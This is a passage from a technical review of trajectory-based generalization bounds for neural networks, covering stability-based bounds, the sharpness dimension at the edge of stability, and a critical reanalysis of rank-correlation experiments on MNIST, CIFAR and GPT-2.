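worst-case gap ≤ 2 Rad + (ln p + ln(1/δ)) / λ + 9λB² / (8n).

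The proof first considers a set of models that does not depend on the data. By symmetrization, its worst-case gap minus 2 Rad is at most 0 on average. Replacing one example changes this difference by at most 3B/n, so it rarely rises far above its average. The same is true for a random set drawn from the prior, and moving from the prior to the trained distribution introduces ln p. With the best λ, the last two terms add up to 3B √((ln p + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which is the earlier dependence term with ln p in place of I.

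The natural choice of prior is the average distribution of trajectories over all possible training sets. Dupuis and colleagues proved that, with this prior, ln p is never larger than I, and it can be much smaller. Suppose 99.9% of training sets lead to one trajectory and the remaining 0.1% lead to another. Then I = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, but ln p is about 0.001 in nearly all runs.

This approach also improved the fractal bounds. Dupuis and colleagues recovered the bound that uses the loss-based dimension, with the usual 1/√n rate. They dropped the assumption that removing an example barely moves the centres of the covers, which had slowed the rate in 2023, but had to assume that the limit defining the dimension converges at a similar speed for all n. The same method gives a lower bound on the worst-case gap, but this bound subtracts the information term, so it is useless when the trajectory depends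 strongly on the data.

The averaged prior is hard to use for a real network because it requires the unknown data distribution. It also fails for the single-weight example, where the trajectory has probability 1 given the training data and probability 0 under the averaged prior, so p is infinite.

Researchers can calculate the information term for Langevin dynamics, a form of training that adds Gaussian noise to every step. The prior can be the same process without the gradient, a random walk. If a gradient moves the weights by a distance g and the noise has standard deviation s in each weight, the step adds g²/(2s²) to the average of ln p. Dupuis and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for continuous time and used it to bound the worst-case gap, averaged over the noise. They assume nothing about the shape of the loss surface beyond smoothness and a Lipschitz condition.

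This bound is small only when the noise is very large. With n = 50,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, a dependence term of 0.1 allows a total of about 108. Over 5,000 equal steps, the gradient can then move the weights by only about 0.21s per step. In a network with 278,800 weights, the noise in a single step has a typical length of about 528s, roughly 2,500 times as long.

A second prior follows the gradient of the population error. Its penalty depends on the difference between the training gradient and the population gradient, which shrinks as n grows. This penalty term falls like 1/n but still increases with training time, and the theorem requires a Lipschitz constant to bound it.

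### Stability of a set of models

The other approach avoids information theory and measures how much the result of training depends on individual examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced the classical notion of stability, for an algorithm that returns a single model. The algorithm is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the model's loss on any example by at most β. The expected gap is then at most β, because a training example and a new one differ only in whether the algorithm trained on them.

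Foster and colleagues extended this to sets of models. A set is stable with parameter β if, when one training example is replaced, every model in the old set has a counterpart in the new set whose loss on every example differs by at most β. A fixed set has β = 0. The lookup model has β = 1, because removing an image from its memory can change the loss on that image from 0 to 1. The single-weight example, which had infinite mutual information, has β of at most 1/n, because replacing one number between 0 and 1 changes the average by at most 1/n.

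A set of models can be stable even when the choice of a model within it is not. Distillation, for example, first trains a complex model, then replaces it with a simpler one that makes similar predictions. If changing one training example barely changes the complex model, and the family of simple models is rich enough, then the set of all simple models close to the complex one also barely changes, though the model chosen from that set may still change a lot.

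For losses between 0 and 1, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-case gap ≤ 2R + (1 + 2βn) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

If β is about 1/n, the last term falls at the usual rate of 1/√n. R is a modified Rademacher complexity that accounts for retraining. Computing it means, for each pattern of signs, replacing the training examples at the minus signs with examples from a second sample, training on the mixture, and measuring how well the resulting set's losses on the second sample match the signs. For the lookup model, the loss is 0 on the second-sample examples that entered the training set and averages 0.9 on the others. R is therefore 0.45, and 2R equals the true gap of 0.9.

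The drawback is that R depends on the sets from many training runs, so the lifetime sum or positive magnitude of one recorded trajectory does not directly bound R.

### Replacing a group of examples

Earlier experiments on trajectories had left out the information term. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) removed it from the theorem itself in *Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability*, which they have since retitled *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. Their result keeps the complexity of the actual trajectory but has a slower rate.

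The bounds use random set stability, which adapts the definition of Foster and colleagues to algorithms with random choices, such as the order of batches. The definition considers any rule that picks one model from a trajectory, for example the model with the largest gap. It then compares that trajectory with the one produced by replacing J training examples and training again with the same random choices. Training is stable with parameter β if the new trajectory always contains a model whose loss on any given example differs from the picked model's loss by at most Jβ, on average over the random choices.

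The proof splits the n training examples into groups of J and compares each group with fresh examples:

1. Let w be the model in the trajectory with the largest gap. Its gap is the average, over all groups, of its population error minus its average loss on the group.
2. For one group, replace the J examples with fresh ones and train again. The new trajectory contains a partner w′ of w. Using w′ instead of w changes the population error by at most Jβ and the loss on the original group by at most Jβ, on average.
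3. The new run did not use the original group. For the new trajectory, those J examples are therefore as good as test data.
4. Symmetrization is now valid, because the trajectory is independent of the examples that trade places. It bounds the remaining difference by twice the Rademacher complexity of the trajectory on J new examples.

The result is

expected worst-case gap ≤ 2 · expected Rad_J + 2Jβ,

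where Rad_J is the Rademacher complexity on J examples that are independent of the trajectory. A larger group makes Rad_J smaller, since it falls like 1/√J, but it also means a larger change in the training set. Choosing J = β^(−2/3) makes both terms proportional to β^(1/3). Inserting the covering argument for lifetime sums gives, for every α above 0 and up to 1,

expected worst-case gap ≤ β^(1/3) · ( 2 + 2B + 2B · expected √(2 ln(1 + K·E_α)) ),

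with K = 2(2L√n/B)^α as before. Tuci and colleagues proved a similar bound with positive magnitude.

If β = 1/n, the bound falls like n^(−1/3), ignoring the logarithm. This is slower than the usual 1/√n. With n = 50,000 and B = 1, the theorem gives a bound of 0.11 even for a trajectory whose lifetime sum is 0. Counting 5,000 iterates instead of using topology gives 0.26 with the best group size, about 2,200. Reducing the 0.26 to 0.05 would take over 7 million examples.

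The theorem bounds only the average worst-case gap over training sets and random choices. It does not give a bound that holds with 95% probability for a particular run. If the worst-case gap is never negative, Markov's inequality implies only that the gap exceeds twice the bound in at most half of all runs.

The theorem also requires Euclidean distance and a Lipschitz constant. The loss-based distance compares two models only on the training examples, but Rad_J involves examples from outside the training set, where the two models could behave very differently. The later version of the theorem needs the Lipschitz constant only on the trajectory, not the whole weight space.

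### How stable training is

The theorem is useful only if β is small. Tuci and colleagues bound β by L times the sum, over all iterates, of a more familiar quantity δ_k, the average distance that the k-th iterate moves when one training example changes. The sum appears because the picked model could be any iterate, and the proof bounds the largest change by the sum of all the changes.

The sum can be a very pessimistic bound on β. In the single-weight example with a learning rate below 1, every iterate is a fixed fraction of the average, so each moves by at most 1/n. Each iterate can be paired with the same step of the retrained run, so β is at most 1/n however long the run is. For 5,000 steps and n = 50,000, the sum can come close to 0.1, nearly 5,000 times 1/n.

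For convex, smooth losses, each step with the replaced example increases the distance between the two runs by at most 2ηL, where η is the learning rate, and the other steps do not increase it. With a batch of one example, the replaced example comes up about k/n times in k steps, so δ_k is at most 2ηLk/n. Summing over T steps gives β of about ηL²T²/n, which matches the worst-case order of T²/n that the paper reports. With η = 0.01, L = 1, T = 5,000 and n = 50,000, β is 5. Since losses between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing here. With the same η and L, β would be 1/n only for a run of ten steps.

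Tuci and colleagues also prove a result for non-convex losses, a setting closer to neural networks. They assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, that training keeps the weights within a ball, and that the learning rate falls at least as fast as c/k, for a small enough constant c. β falls like 1/n when the number of steps T is fixed, but grows at least in proportion to T. The result does not cover the constant learning rates that trajectory studies use.

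### Estimating the bound for two networks

Theory gives no small value of β for a real network, so Tuci and colleagues estimated it by retraining. They used two networks. One was a vision transformer with about 1.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The other was GraphSAGE, a graph network with about 0.2 million weights, trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with each image represented as a graph of superpixels (small patches of similar pixels).

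They trained each network twice with the same random choices, replacing 50 training examples with unseen ones in the second run. For each model in the first trajectory, they found the model in the second with the most similar losses, then took the largest difference in loss across these pairs. They repeated this for several random seeds. In the first version of the paper, which tested only the transformer, the difference shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 images, both for random initial weights and for networks that had already converged.

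The method probably underestimates β. The definition requires a small difference on every possible example, but the algorithm averages the differences over at most 500 examples. If the loss changes by 1 on 50 of them and stays the same on the other 450, the average is 0.1 although the worst change is 1. The algorithm also tests a random replacement of 50 examples rather than the most harmful one. The estimate is cautious in another respect, because it takes the worst model in each run, while the theorem averages over the random choices for a single rule.

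The first version measured stability with Adam and a learning rate of 10^(−6). Adam usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 5,000 steps would move a weight by about 0.005 at most. Such small changes make stability easier to achieve. For the later experiments, the text gives learning rates of 10^(−6) and 10^(−5), but the table gives 10^(−4) and 10^(−5), so it is unclear which rates were used for the estimates.

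These estimates of β gave the bounds of 48% to 105% from the last section, against worst-case gaps of about 5% to 13%. Tuci and colleagues evaluated

2 √( 2 ln T / J ) + 2Jβ,

where T is the number of iterates, so no topological quantity enters.

They also used groups that were too small. Their appendix gives the best J as 2^(−1/3) · β^(−2/3) · (ln T)^(−1/3), but minimizing the expression gives an exponent of +1/3 on ln T. The reported values match T = 500 and groups of 50 to 250 examples. For T = 500, the correct formula gives groups 3.4 times as large as theirs.

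For the smallest estimate, with J = 250 and β ≈ 0.00007, the two terms are about 0.45 and 0.03, for a total of 0.48. With J near 880, they are about 0.24 and 0.12, for a total of 0.36. Recalculating all eight estimates this way lowers their range to about 35% to 72%, so none is vacuous, but they are still several times larger than the measured gaps.

These values scale with the cube root of β, which is estimated, so they would roughly double if the true β were ten times the estimate. The smallest reported value would rise from 48% to about 103%, and the smallest recalculated one from about 36% to 77%.

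### The lifetime sum and the sample size

The theorem multiplies the topological factor by β^(1/3), which should shrink as the training set grows. Tuci and colleagues therefore looked at how E_1 changes with n. They trained the two networks on different numbers of examples, with four learning rates and four batch sizes for each, and computed E_1 from Euclidean distances.

With the learning rate fixed, E_1 increased with n and seemed to level off for large n. This is compatible with the theorem, even though the gap usually shrinks with more data, because the bound contains only the logarithm of E_1, which can grow slowly while β^(1/3) falls.

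For each n, they also fitted a straight line to E_1 as a function of the worst-case gap. The slope increased with n, so the same difference in gap corresponded to a larger difference in E_1. The trend was clear for the vision transformer and weaker for GraphSAGE. Positive magnitude behaved similarly at the larger scales they tested, but at scale 0.01 the slope stayed about the same for all n.

Tuci and colleagues consider the steeper lines strong support for their theorem, arguing that the logarithm of E_1 must be at least of order n^(1/3) times the gap when β is about 1/n. But the theorem's constant terms weaken this conclusion. With B = 1, β = 1/n and n = 10,000, the part of the bound that does not involve E_1 is 4/n^(1/3) ≈ 0.19. Any gap below 19 points is therefore compatible with E_1 = 0, and the measured gaps in their bound estimates were no larger than 13 points. The theorem does not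 predict a slope in this range.

The lines could also become steeper because the gaps move closer together, even if E_1 does not change. Suppose E_1 ranges from 10 to 20 across the learning rates and batch sizes, both for n = 100 and for n = 10,000. If the gap ranges from 40 to 60 points at n = 100 and from 5 to 10 points at n = 10,000, the slope rises from 0.5 to 2 per point.

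## Sharpness dimension and training at the edge of stability

A finite training run has dimension zero, so Camuto and colleagues studied the set that SGD approaches in the long run. Their theorem requires steps that shrink distances on average. Training with a large learning rate often breaks this condition, because each step stretches some directions in weight space. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz, Şimşekli and Birdal (April 2026) proposed the sharpness dimension for this case. They estimate it from the curvature of the loss at a single weight vector, without a recorded trajectory or a spanning tree.

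### The stability limit

Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh at every step. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so w jumps back and forth across the minimum while moving closer to it. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so the jumps grow. Gradient descent converges only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

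A network has one such curvature for each weight, given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set, as Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* The largest eigenvalue rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The loss went up on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

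Training doesn't diverge there because the loss is not quadratic, so the curvature changes as the weights move. Tuci and colleagues illustrate this with a loss of two weights,

(x² + y²)/2 − 2 cos(4x) cos(4y),

and a learning rate of 0.15. At the minimum, x = y = 0, the curvature is 33 in every direction, far above the limit of 13.3. A gradient step from a nearby point lands on the other side of the minimum, about four times as far away. However, the cosine part can move a weight by at most 1.2 per step, while the quadratic part pulls it back by 15% of its distance from 0. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at the minimum, but in the long run both weights stay between −8 and 8.

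Cai and colleagues found that the edge of stability was common in the pretraining of language models with up to 787 million weights, but disappeared when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough. They also found negative Hessian eigenvalues in every run. In a direction with negative curvature, the factor 1 − ηh is above 1 at any learning rate, so lowering the learning rate slows the expansion but does not stop it.

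### The attractor

Tuci and colleagues describe SGD as a random dynamical system. Each possible batch defines a map from old weights to new weights, and each training step applies a map chosen at random. The random attractor is defined for a fixed infinite sequence of batches that ends today. If training starts from every point in a bounded region of weights and uses the same batches for each, the whole set of today's weights approaches the attractor as the starting time moves further into the past. The attractor is the smallest closed, bounded set for which this holds for every bounded starting region. It depends on the sequence of batches and on the training data.

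In Camuto and colleagues' example, each step moves the single weight w to either w/3 or w/3 + 2/3. Two runs with the same batches get three times closer at every step, so the attractor for a given batch sequence is a single point. The Cantor set is the set of these points over all possible batch sequences. At the edge of stability, some directions expand, so runs with the same batches but slightly different starting weights can move apart, and the attractor for a single batch sequence can be a fractal.

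An attractor exists if training from any bounded region eventually enters some bounded set and stays there. Tuci and colleagues cite earlier work that finds such a set for networks with tanh activations. Other networks may not have one. For example, the cross-entropy of a network that fits its training data can keep falling as the weights grow without limit.

The attractor also contains more than the places where training usually ends up. It must attract every bounded set of starting weights, including a single point. Under full-batch gradient descent, a weight vector with zero gradient never moves, so it must belong to the attractor. The attractor therefore includes every minimum of the training loss, even one that fits the training data but generalizes badly. The worst-case generalization gap over this set may be much larger than the gap of any network that training produces.

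### Counting expanding and contracting directions

The sharpness dimension depends on how one training step stretches small distances. Close to a weight vector, an SGD step acts like the matrix I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss on the batch. Its singular values are the stretching factors |1 − ηh|, one for each eigenvalue h. With η = 0.1:

| Curvature h | Stretching factor | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
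| 21 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |

For each k, let λ_k be the logarithm of the k-th largest stretching factor at the point of the attractor where it is largest, averaged over the batches. Add up λ_1, λ_2 and so on for as long as the total is at least 0. If this works for j directions, the sharpness dimension is

D = j + (λ_1 + … + λ_j) / |λ_(j+1)|.

D is 0 if λ_1 is negative, and equals the number of weights if the total never becomes negative.

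For the values 0.2, −0.05 and −0.3, the running totals are 0.2, 0.15 and −0.15. The total stays nonnegative through the second value, so D = 2 + 0.15/0.3 = 2.5. One step enlarges small areas by a factor of e^0.15 ≈ 1.16 and shrinks small volumes to e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86 of their size, so the dimension lies between 2 and 3, where growth and shrinkage balance.

The formula follows the Kaplan–Yorke dimension from the study of chaos. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) describes that dimension as an estimate of an attractor's dimension by the same interpolation. It uses Lyapunov exponents, which are stretching rates averaged over a very long run. The sharpness dimension uses a single step and takes each stretching factor at its worst point, which can only make it larger.

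Tuci and colleagues argue that the edge of stability corresponds to λ_1 > 0. But negative curvature also makes λ_1 positive, at any learning rate. Cai and colleagues' results imply that λ_1 would remain positive in language-model training even after the learning rate has become too small for the edge of stability.

### The theorem

The proof shows that the attractor's box dimension is at most D. It starts with a cover of the attractor by small balls of radius R. One training step turns each ball into approximately an ellipsoid, whose half-axes are 1.22R, 0.95R and 0.74R with the values above. Covering this ellipsoid with balls of radius 0.74R takes about (1.22/0.74) · (0.95/0.74) ≈ 2.1 ≈ e^0.75 balls. After k steps, the number of balls has grown by a factor of e^(0.75k) and their radius has shrunk by a factor of e^(0.3k). The attractor after k steps has the same distribution as the original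 one, so the ratio 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 bounds its box dimension.

Each round of covering also introduces an extra constant factor, which could be as large as 3 to the power of the number of weights. The proof removes this factor by treating m training steps as one and letting m grow, so that the factor's contribution per step goes to 0.

The theorem assumes the following:

- The loss lies between 0 and B and has Lipschitz constant L.
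- Each step is a twice differentiable function of the weights, and the average logarithms of its first and second derivatives are finite.
- The attractor exists and is unique.
- No step flattens any direction completely at any point of the attractor (non-singularity). For SGD, this means that no batch has a curvature of exactly 1/η there.
- The running total of the λ_k starts at 0 or above and eventually becomes negative.
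- Over many steps, volumes grow at the same exponential rate everywhere on the attractor (bounded distortion).

With probability at least 1 − δ − γ, the worst-case gap over the attractor is then at most

2Lr + 2B √( 4D ln(1/r) / n ) + ( I + ln(1/δ) + CB² ) / √n

for all r below a threshold that depends on n and γ. I is the total mutual information between the attractor and the training data, and C is an unspecified constant. The unknown threshold from the earlier fractal bounds therefore remains, and so does the unknown information term. I is also more costly here, because it is outside the square root. With n = 60,000 and B = 1, a value of I = 100 adds 0.41, compared with about 0.09 in the bounds for lifetime sums. The cause is a free parameter that the proof sets to √n, and a better choice would remove most of the difference.

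A second version uses random set stability instead of mutual information. It bounds the expected worst-case gap by

2B/n + 2Lr + 2β^(1/3) · ( 1 + B √(4D ln(1/r)) ),

where β is the stability parameter.

### How small the dimension has to be

For n = 60,000 (the number of training images in MNIST) and B = L = 1, the example with D = 2.5 gives a complexity term of 0.06 at r = 1/√n. The bound would be informative if networks had dimensions this low. But once D exceeds about 1,050, the first two terms add up to more than 1 at every r. In the stability version, this happens at a dimension of about 24, even with the favorable value β = 1/n.

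Tuci and colleagues emphasize that D is strictly smaller than the number of weights, and present this as an explanation of why networks with very many weights generalize. But D can be smaller than the number of weights and still be too large for a useful bound. Their smallest network has 12,960 weights, and a dimension of 12,959 would give a complexity term of 4.4.

The Hessian's spectrum suggests that D is large. Every direction with curvature 0 or below has a stretching factor of at least 1, so each one adds a full dimension. Directions with a tiny positive curvature barely reduce the running total, so D can include thousands of them before the total becomes negative. Tuci and colleagues report that a large fraction of GPT-2's Hessian eigenvalues lie near 0. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and WikiText-2, its training text in their experiment, has about 2 million words. Even if every word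 counted as an independent example, the bound would be vacuous for any D above about 35,000, or 0.03% of the number of weights.

In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are black in every training image. A weight that connects one of these pixels to the first hidden layer never affects the training loss, so its curvature is 0 and it adds 1 to D. The smallest MNIST network has 16 units in that layer, so D is at least 67 · 16 = 1,072. The larger one has 200 units, so D is at least 13,400. The generalization bound is vacuous for both networks.

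These weights also violate the theorem's assumption that a bounded set attracts every starting point. They have zero gradient and the experiments used no weight decay, so they never change from their initial values. One could leave them out of the calculation, since they don't affect training, but the remaining flat directions would still count.

Weight decay helps only a little. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies flat directions by 0.99995, which subtracts about 0.00005 per direction from the running total. One expanding direction with λ_1 = 0.2 therefore offsets about 4,000 flat ones. The bound for MNIST is still above 1.

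The example with two weights has the same problem. Tuci and colleagues add random noise to it, but without the noise, the minimum at 0 is a fixed point and belongs to the attractor. Both stretching factors there are 3.95, so D = 2, the number of weights. Their figure shows 600,000 starting points collapsing onto a thin fractal, but the theorem covers a larger set.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026) summarize the whole spectrum differently. In *Rényi Sharpness*, they argue that generalization depends on how unevenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread. D instead depends on how many directions can be included before contraction outweighs expansion, so the two measures can rank networks differently.

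### Estimating the spectrum

The theorem defines λ_k using the worst point of the attractor, which nobody can find for a network. Tuci and colleagues instead take one weight vector near the end of training, compute the stretching factors for several random batches, and average their logarithms. Their estimate of the dimension can therefore be smaller than the theorem's D, and their experiments test the estimate.

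Working with the full Hessian takes a lot of memory and time, even at one weight vector. It has one entry for each pair of weights, so at 32 bits per entry it takes up 0.7 gigabytes for the network with 12,960 weights, 311 gigabytes for the one with 278,800, and about 60 million gigabytes for GPT-2. The time to compute its singular values grows with the cube of the number of weights, so the second network would take about 10,000 times as long as the first.

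For larger networks, stochastic Lanczos quadrature approximates the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues without building the matrix. It only needs to multiply the Hessian by vectors, and each multiplication takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. Each run starts from a random vector of plus and minus ones, multiplies repeatedly by the Hessian of one batch, and produces a small matrix whose eigenvalues, with suitable weights, approximate the distribution. The final estimate is an average over many runs, each with its own batch. The smallest network needed 500 runs of 100 steps, or 50,000 multiplications. Each run also stores one vector per step, and 100 vectors of GPT-2's size take about 50 gigabytes. By comparison, 5,000 recorded copies of GPT-2's weights would take 2,500 gigabytes without random projection.

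Small errors in logarithms near 0 can change D a lot. Suppose one direction has λ_1 = 0.2 and 12,000 others each have a logarithm of −0.0001. Only 2,000 of these can be included before the sum of the logarithms becomes negative, so D is about 2,001. If their true value is −0.00001, all 12,000 can be included. With a learning rate of 0.1, this difference corresponds to a change in curvature of less than 0.001, while the stability limit is 20.

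### Two networks on MNIST

The first experiment used fully connected ReLU networks with 12,960 weights in three layers. Tuci and colleagues trained them with SGD and cross-entropy for 250 epochs, using five learning rates and five batch sizes. They correlated each measure with the gaps in accuracy and loss between training and test data.

The networks were small enough to compute D from the exact Hessians. The exact D correlated most strongly with the gap, and the Lanczos estimate also did better than the other measures. The persistent homology dimension failed with both Euclidean and loss-based distance. Lifetime sums had a weak positive correlation with the gap, and λ_1 alone had a weak negative one. With 25 networks and no true relationship, Kendall's τ has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so weak correlations on this grid can arise by chance.

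Tuci and colleagues suggest that trajectory measures may fail when networks train at the edge of stability. The grid has no comparison with networks trained away from that edge, so other explanations remain possible, such as network size. These networks are much smaller than those in earlier trajectory studies.

The second experiment repeated the grid on a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, trained for 100 epochs. The persistent homology dimension of the last 5,000 training steps scored best on the average of the two granulated coefficients, followed closely by the Lanczos estimate of D. Lifetime sums, computed from 5,000 additional steps after training, did about as well.

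The sharpness dimension was ahead only on the overall τ. The learning rate η can inflate this τ by itself, and it enters the stretching factors |1 − ηh| directly. The comparison did not include η as a baseline, so the advantage on the larger network is weak evidence that D contains more information about the gap than the hyperparameters do.

The theorem does not cover either experiment, because ReLU networks are not twice differentiable and cross-entropy has no upper limit.

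### Grokking

To study grokking, Tuci and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers modulo 97, using 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs for training. In the main experiments, the networks had two layers with 32 hidden units and the smooth activation function GELU, and they trained for 20,000 epochs using SGD with momentum and weight decay. The researchers computed each measure at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and correlated it with the gap during the run.

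The correlations for D were comparable to or higher than those for lifetime sums, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). The two Hessian baselines did worse in one configuration, while lifetime sums were stable across all configurations. Computing D requires the weights at one checkpoint, whereas computing a lifetime sum requires weights from a stretch of the trajectory.

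In additional runs with three-layer ReLU networks and no momentum, the behavior varied. In one run, D rose while test accuracy improved slowly, dropped sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again once accuracy reached 100%. The other measures fell steadily. Tuci and colleagues consider the sharp drop a sign that D reflects the transition. But the gap was zero when D rose again, so a high D did not indicate a large gap at that stage.

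The baselines for D do not include the norm of the weights, which weight decay tends to reduce during this kind of training. The largest eigenvalue and the trace are stronger baselines than those Tang and colleagues used for their loop lifetimes, but a simpler quantity could still explain the drop.

### GPT-2 under three optimizers

The largest experiment trained GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-2. It covered 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SGD, 25 for SGD with momentum, and 36 for AdamW, where weight decay also varied. The targets were the gaps in loss and 0–1 error.

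Tuci and colleagues compared three ways of computing D from the Lanczos output: using a histogram of the eigenvalues, smoothing the distribution, and replacing the smoothed distribution with a list of representative eigenvalues. The two methods based on smoothing had the most consistent positive correlations with the gaps across the three optimizers. The persistent homology dimension and lifetime sums were useful in some settings but less consistent. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was unreliable. Under AdamW it had a strong negative correlation with the loss gap, so networks with sharper minima tended to have smaller gaps.

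Using a histogram instead of smoothing changed the correlations, even though both start from the same Lanczos runs. This is consistent with D being sensitive to eigenvalues near 0, where smoothing moves the most mass.

The estimate is also furthest from the theory for AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight and keeps running averages from earlier steps. The matrix I − ηH therefore does not describe how an AdamW step stretches distances. Tuci and colleagues still compute D from |1 − ηh| for all three optimizers and leave extending the theory to adaptive optimizers for future work. The consistent correlations under AdamW are thus an empirical result about a summary of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and no theorem covers them.

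## How well the trajectory measures track the gap in experiments

Most of the evidence that trajectory measures predict the generalization gap comes from grids of learning rates and batch sizes, like those used in the last section to compare the sharpness dimension with older measures. This evidence therefore depends heavily on what the researchers held fixed and which simple baselines they included.

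### The common design

Researchers choose a network and a data set, then train the network once for each combination of learning rate and batch size, usually with six values of each, which gives 36 runs. After each run converges, they record the weights over 5,000 more steps and compute a measure from them. They then rank the runs by this measure and by their gaps. The gap is the difference between training and test accuracy for classifiers, and between training and test loss for regression.

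Dupuis and colleagues trained with plain SGD at constant learning rates. For image data, the learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.1 and the batch sizes from 32 to 256, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size varied by a factor of 160. For MNIST and California house-price data, they repeated the grid with ten random seeds, for a total of 360 training runs per network.

They report Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations over the whole grid, and the granulated Kendall coefficients for learning rate and batch size with their mean Ψ. If a measure were unrelated to the gap, Kendall's τ over 36 runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, and each granulated coefficient about 0.14. A single value below about 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that a measure tracks the gap.

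Granulated coefficients do not rule out that a hyperparameter drives both the measure and the gap. To test whether a measure adds information beyond the two hyperparameters, one has to include them as baselines or compare runs in which both are the same.

### The dimension in 2021 and 2023

Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet, fully connected networks with five and seven layers, and a nine-layer convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of their evidence is scatter plots, in which lower dimension goes with higher test accuracy.

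They give rank correlations only for AlexNet trained with SGD. Kendall's coefficient was 0.933 at a batch size of 64, 0.357 at 100 and 0.733 at 128. Only the learning rate varied within each of these groups, so it might have tracked the gap equally well on its own. They also report an average p-value of 0.0157 over the batch sizes on CIFAR-100. An average of p-values is not a p-value, but twice the average is a valid one, and here that is 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Plots for the adaptive optimizers Adam and RMSProp show a relationship in the same direction. For comparison, they tried the activation-based method of Corneanu and colleagues, but found that it did not scale and often gave degenerate results.

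Dupuis and colleagues replaced these small samples with the full grid, and compared Euclidean distance with their loss-based distance:

| Network and data | ρ, Euclidean | ρ, loss-based | Ψ, Euclidean | Ψ, loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, housing | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Seven layers, housing | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Five layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
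| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Here ρ is Spearman's coefficient. The loss-based distance does better in every row. The improvement is large for the seven-layer network on housing data, but on MNIST the differences in Ψ are smaller than the variation between seeds. Dupuis and colleagues write that a larger model seemed to improve the correlation in all experiments. It did on MNIST, but on housing data the seven-layer network did worse than the five-layer one with both distances.

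The results also depend on which gap is used. When Dupuis and colleagues used the gap in cross-entropy instead of the gap in accuracy, the learning-rate coefficient of the loss-based dimension fell from 0.84 to 0.30 in the five-layer MNIST network, but was still 0.80 in the seven-layer network.

They also trained ResNet-18 on a grid of four learning rates and four batch sizes, recording 2,000 steps and using 5% of the training examples to compute the distances. On CIFAR-10, every run reached 100% training accuracy, and in the plot the dimension correlates well with the gap at low learning rates and large batch sizes. On CIFAR-100, they stopped after 100,000 steps, when some runs had not yet fitted the training data. The dimension tracked the gap only among the runs with at least 98% training accuracy. Dupuis and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimension is informative only once the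 weights have reached a stable distribution.

In a further experiment, they plotted the part of their bound without the information term against the gap and found a good correlation. This part increases with the dimension, and they used the same B, the largest loss on any example in any run, for all runs. It therefore ranks the runs exactly as the dimension does, so the plot adds no evidence about how well the dimension predicts the gap. The values of this part were well above the gap, which they attribute to their rough estimate of B.

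### Transformers and graph networks

Andreeva and colleagues compared the dimension with lifetime sums and magnitude on larger networks. They used three vision transformers (ViT, Swin and CaiT) with 2.7 to 8.1 million weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two graph networks (GraphSAGE and GatedGCN) on the superpixel version of MNIST.

Their design differs from the earlier one in two ways. First, all 36 runs in a grid start from the same trained weights, which already classify the training set correctly, and continue for 5,000 steps, usually with Adam. Each run uses its own combination of learning rate and batch size. Second, they measured test accuracy every 100 steps and defined the gap as the final training accuracy minus the lowest of these test accuracies, because the theorems concern the worst-case gap.

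The two accuracies in this definition can belong to different weight vectors. Suppose a high learning rate briefly lowers a network's accuracy to 70% on the training data and 60% on the test data, and its training accuracy then returns to 100%. The definition gives a gap of 40 points, although the gap was 10 points during the drop. The gap defined this way thus partly reflects how far a run strays from its starting point, which is close to what a lifetime sum measures. Andreeva and colleagues repeated the comparison for ViT on CIFAR-10 using the gap at the last step. Lifetime sums and positive magnitude still did well, though slightly less so at high learning rates, while Ψ for the dimension rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

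These are the granulated coefficients in the main experiments, with the loss-based distance. In each pair, the value for the dimension comes first and the value for the lifetime sum E_1 second:

| Network and data | Learning rate | Batch size | Mean Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 / 0.95 | −0.67 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.81 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 / 0.78 | −0.71 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.74 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 / 0.97 | −0.57 / 0.58 | 0.19 / 0.77 |
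| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 / 0.69 | −0.47 / 0.47 | 0.11 / 0.58 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 / 0.91 | −0.19 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.62 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.67 / 0.67 | −0.13 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.40 |
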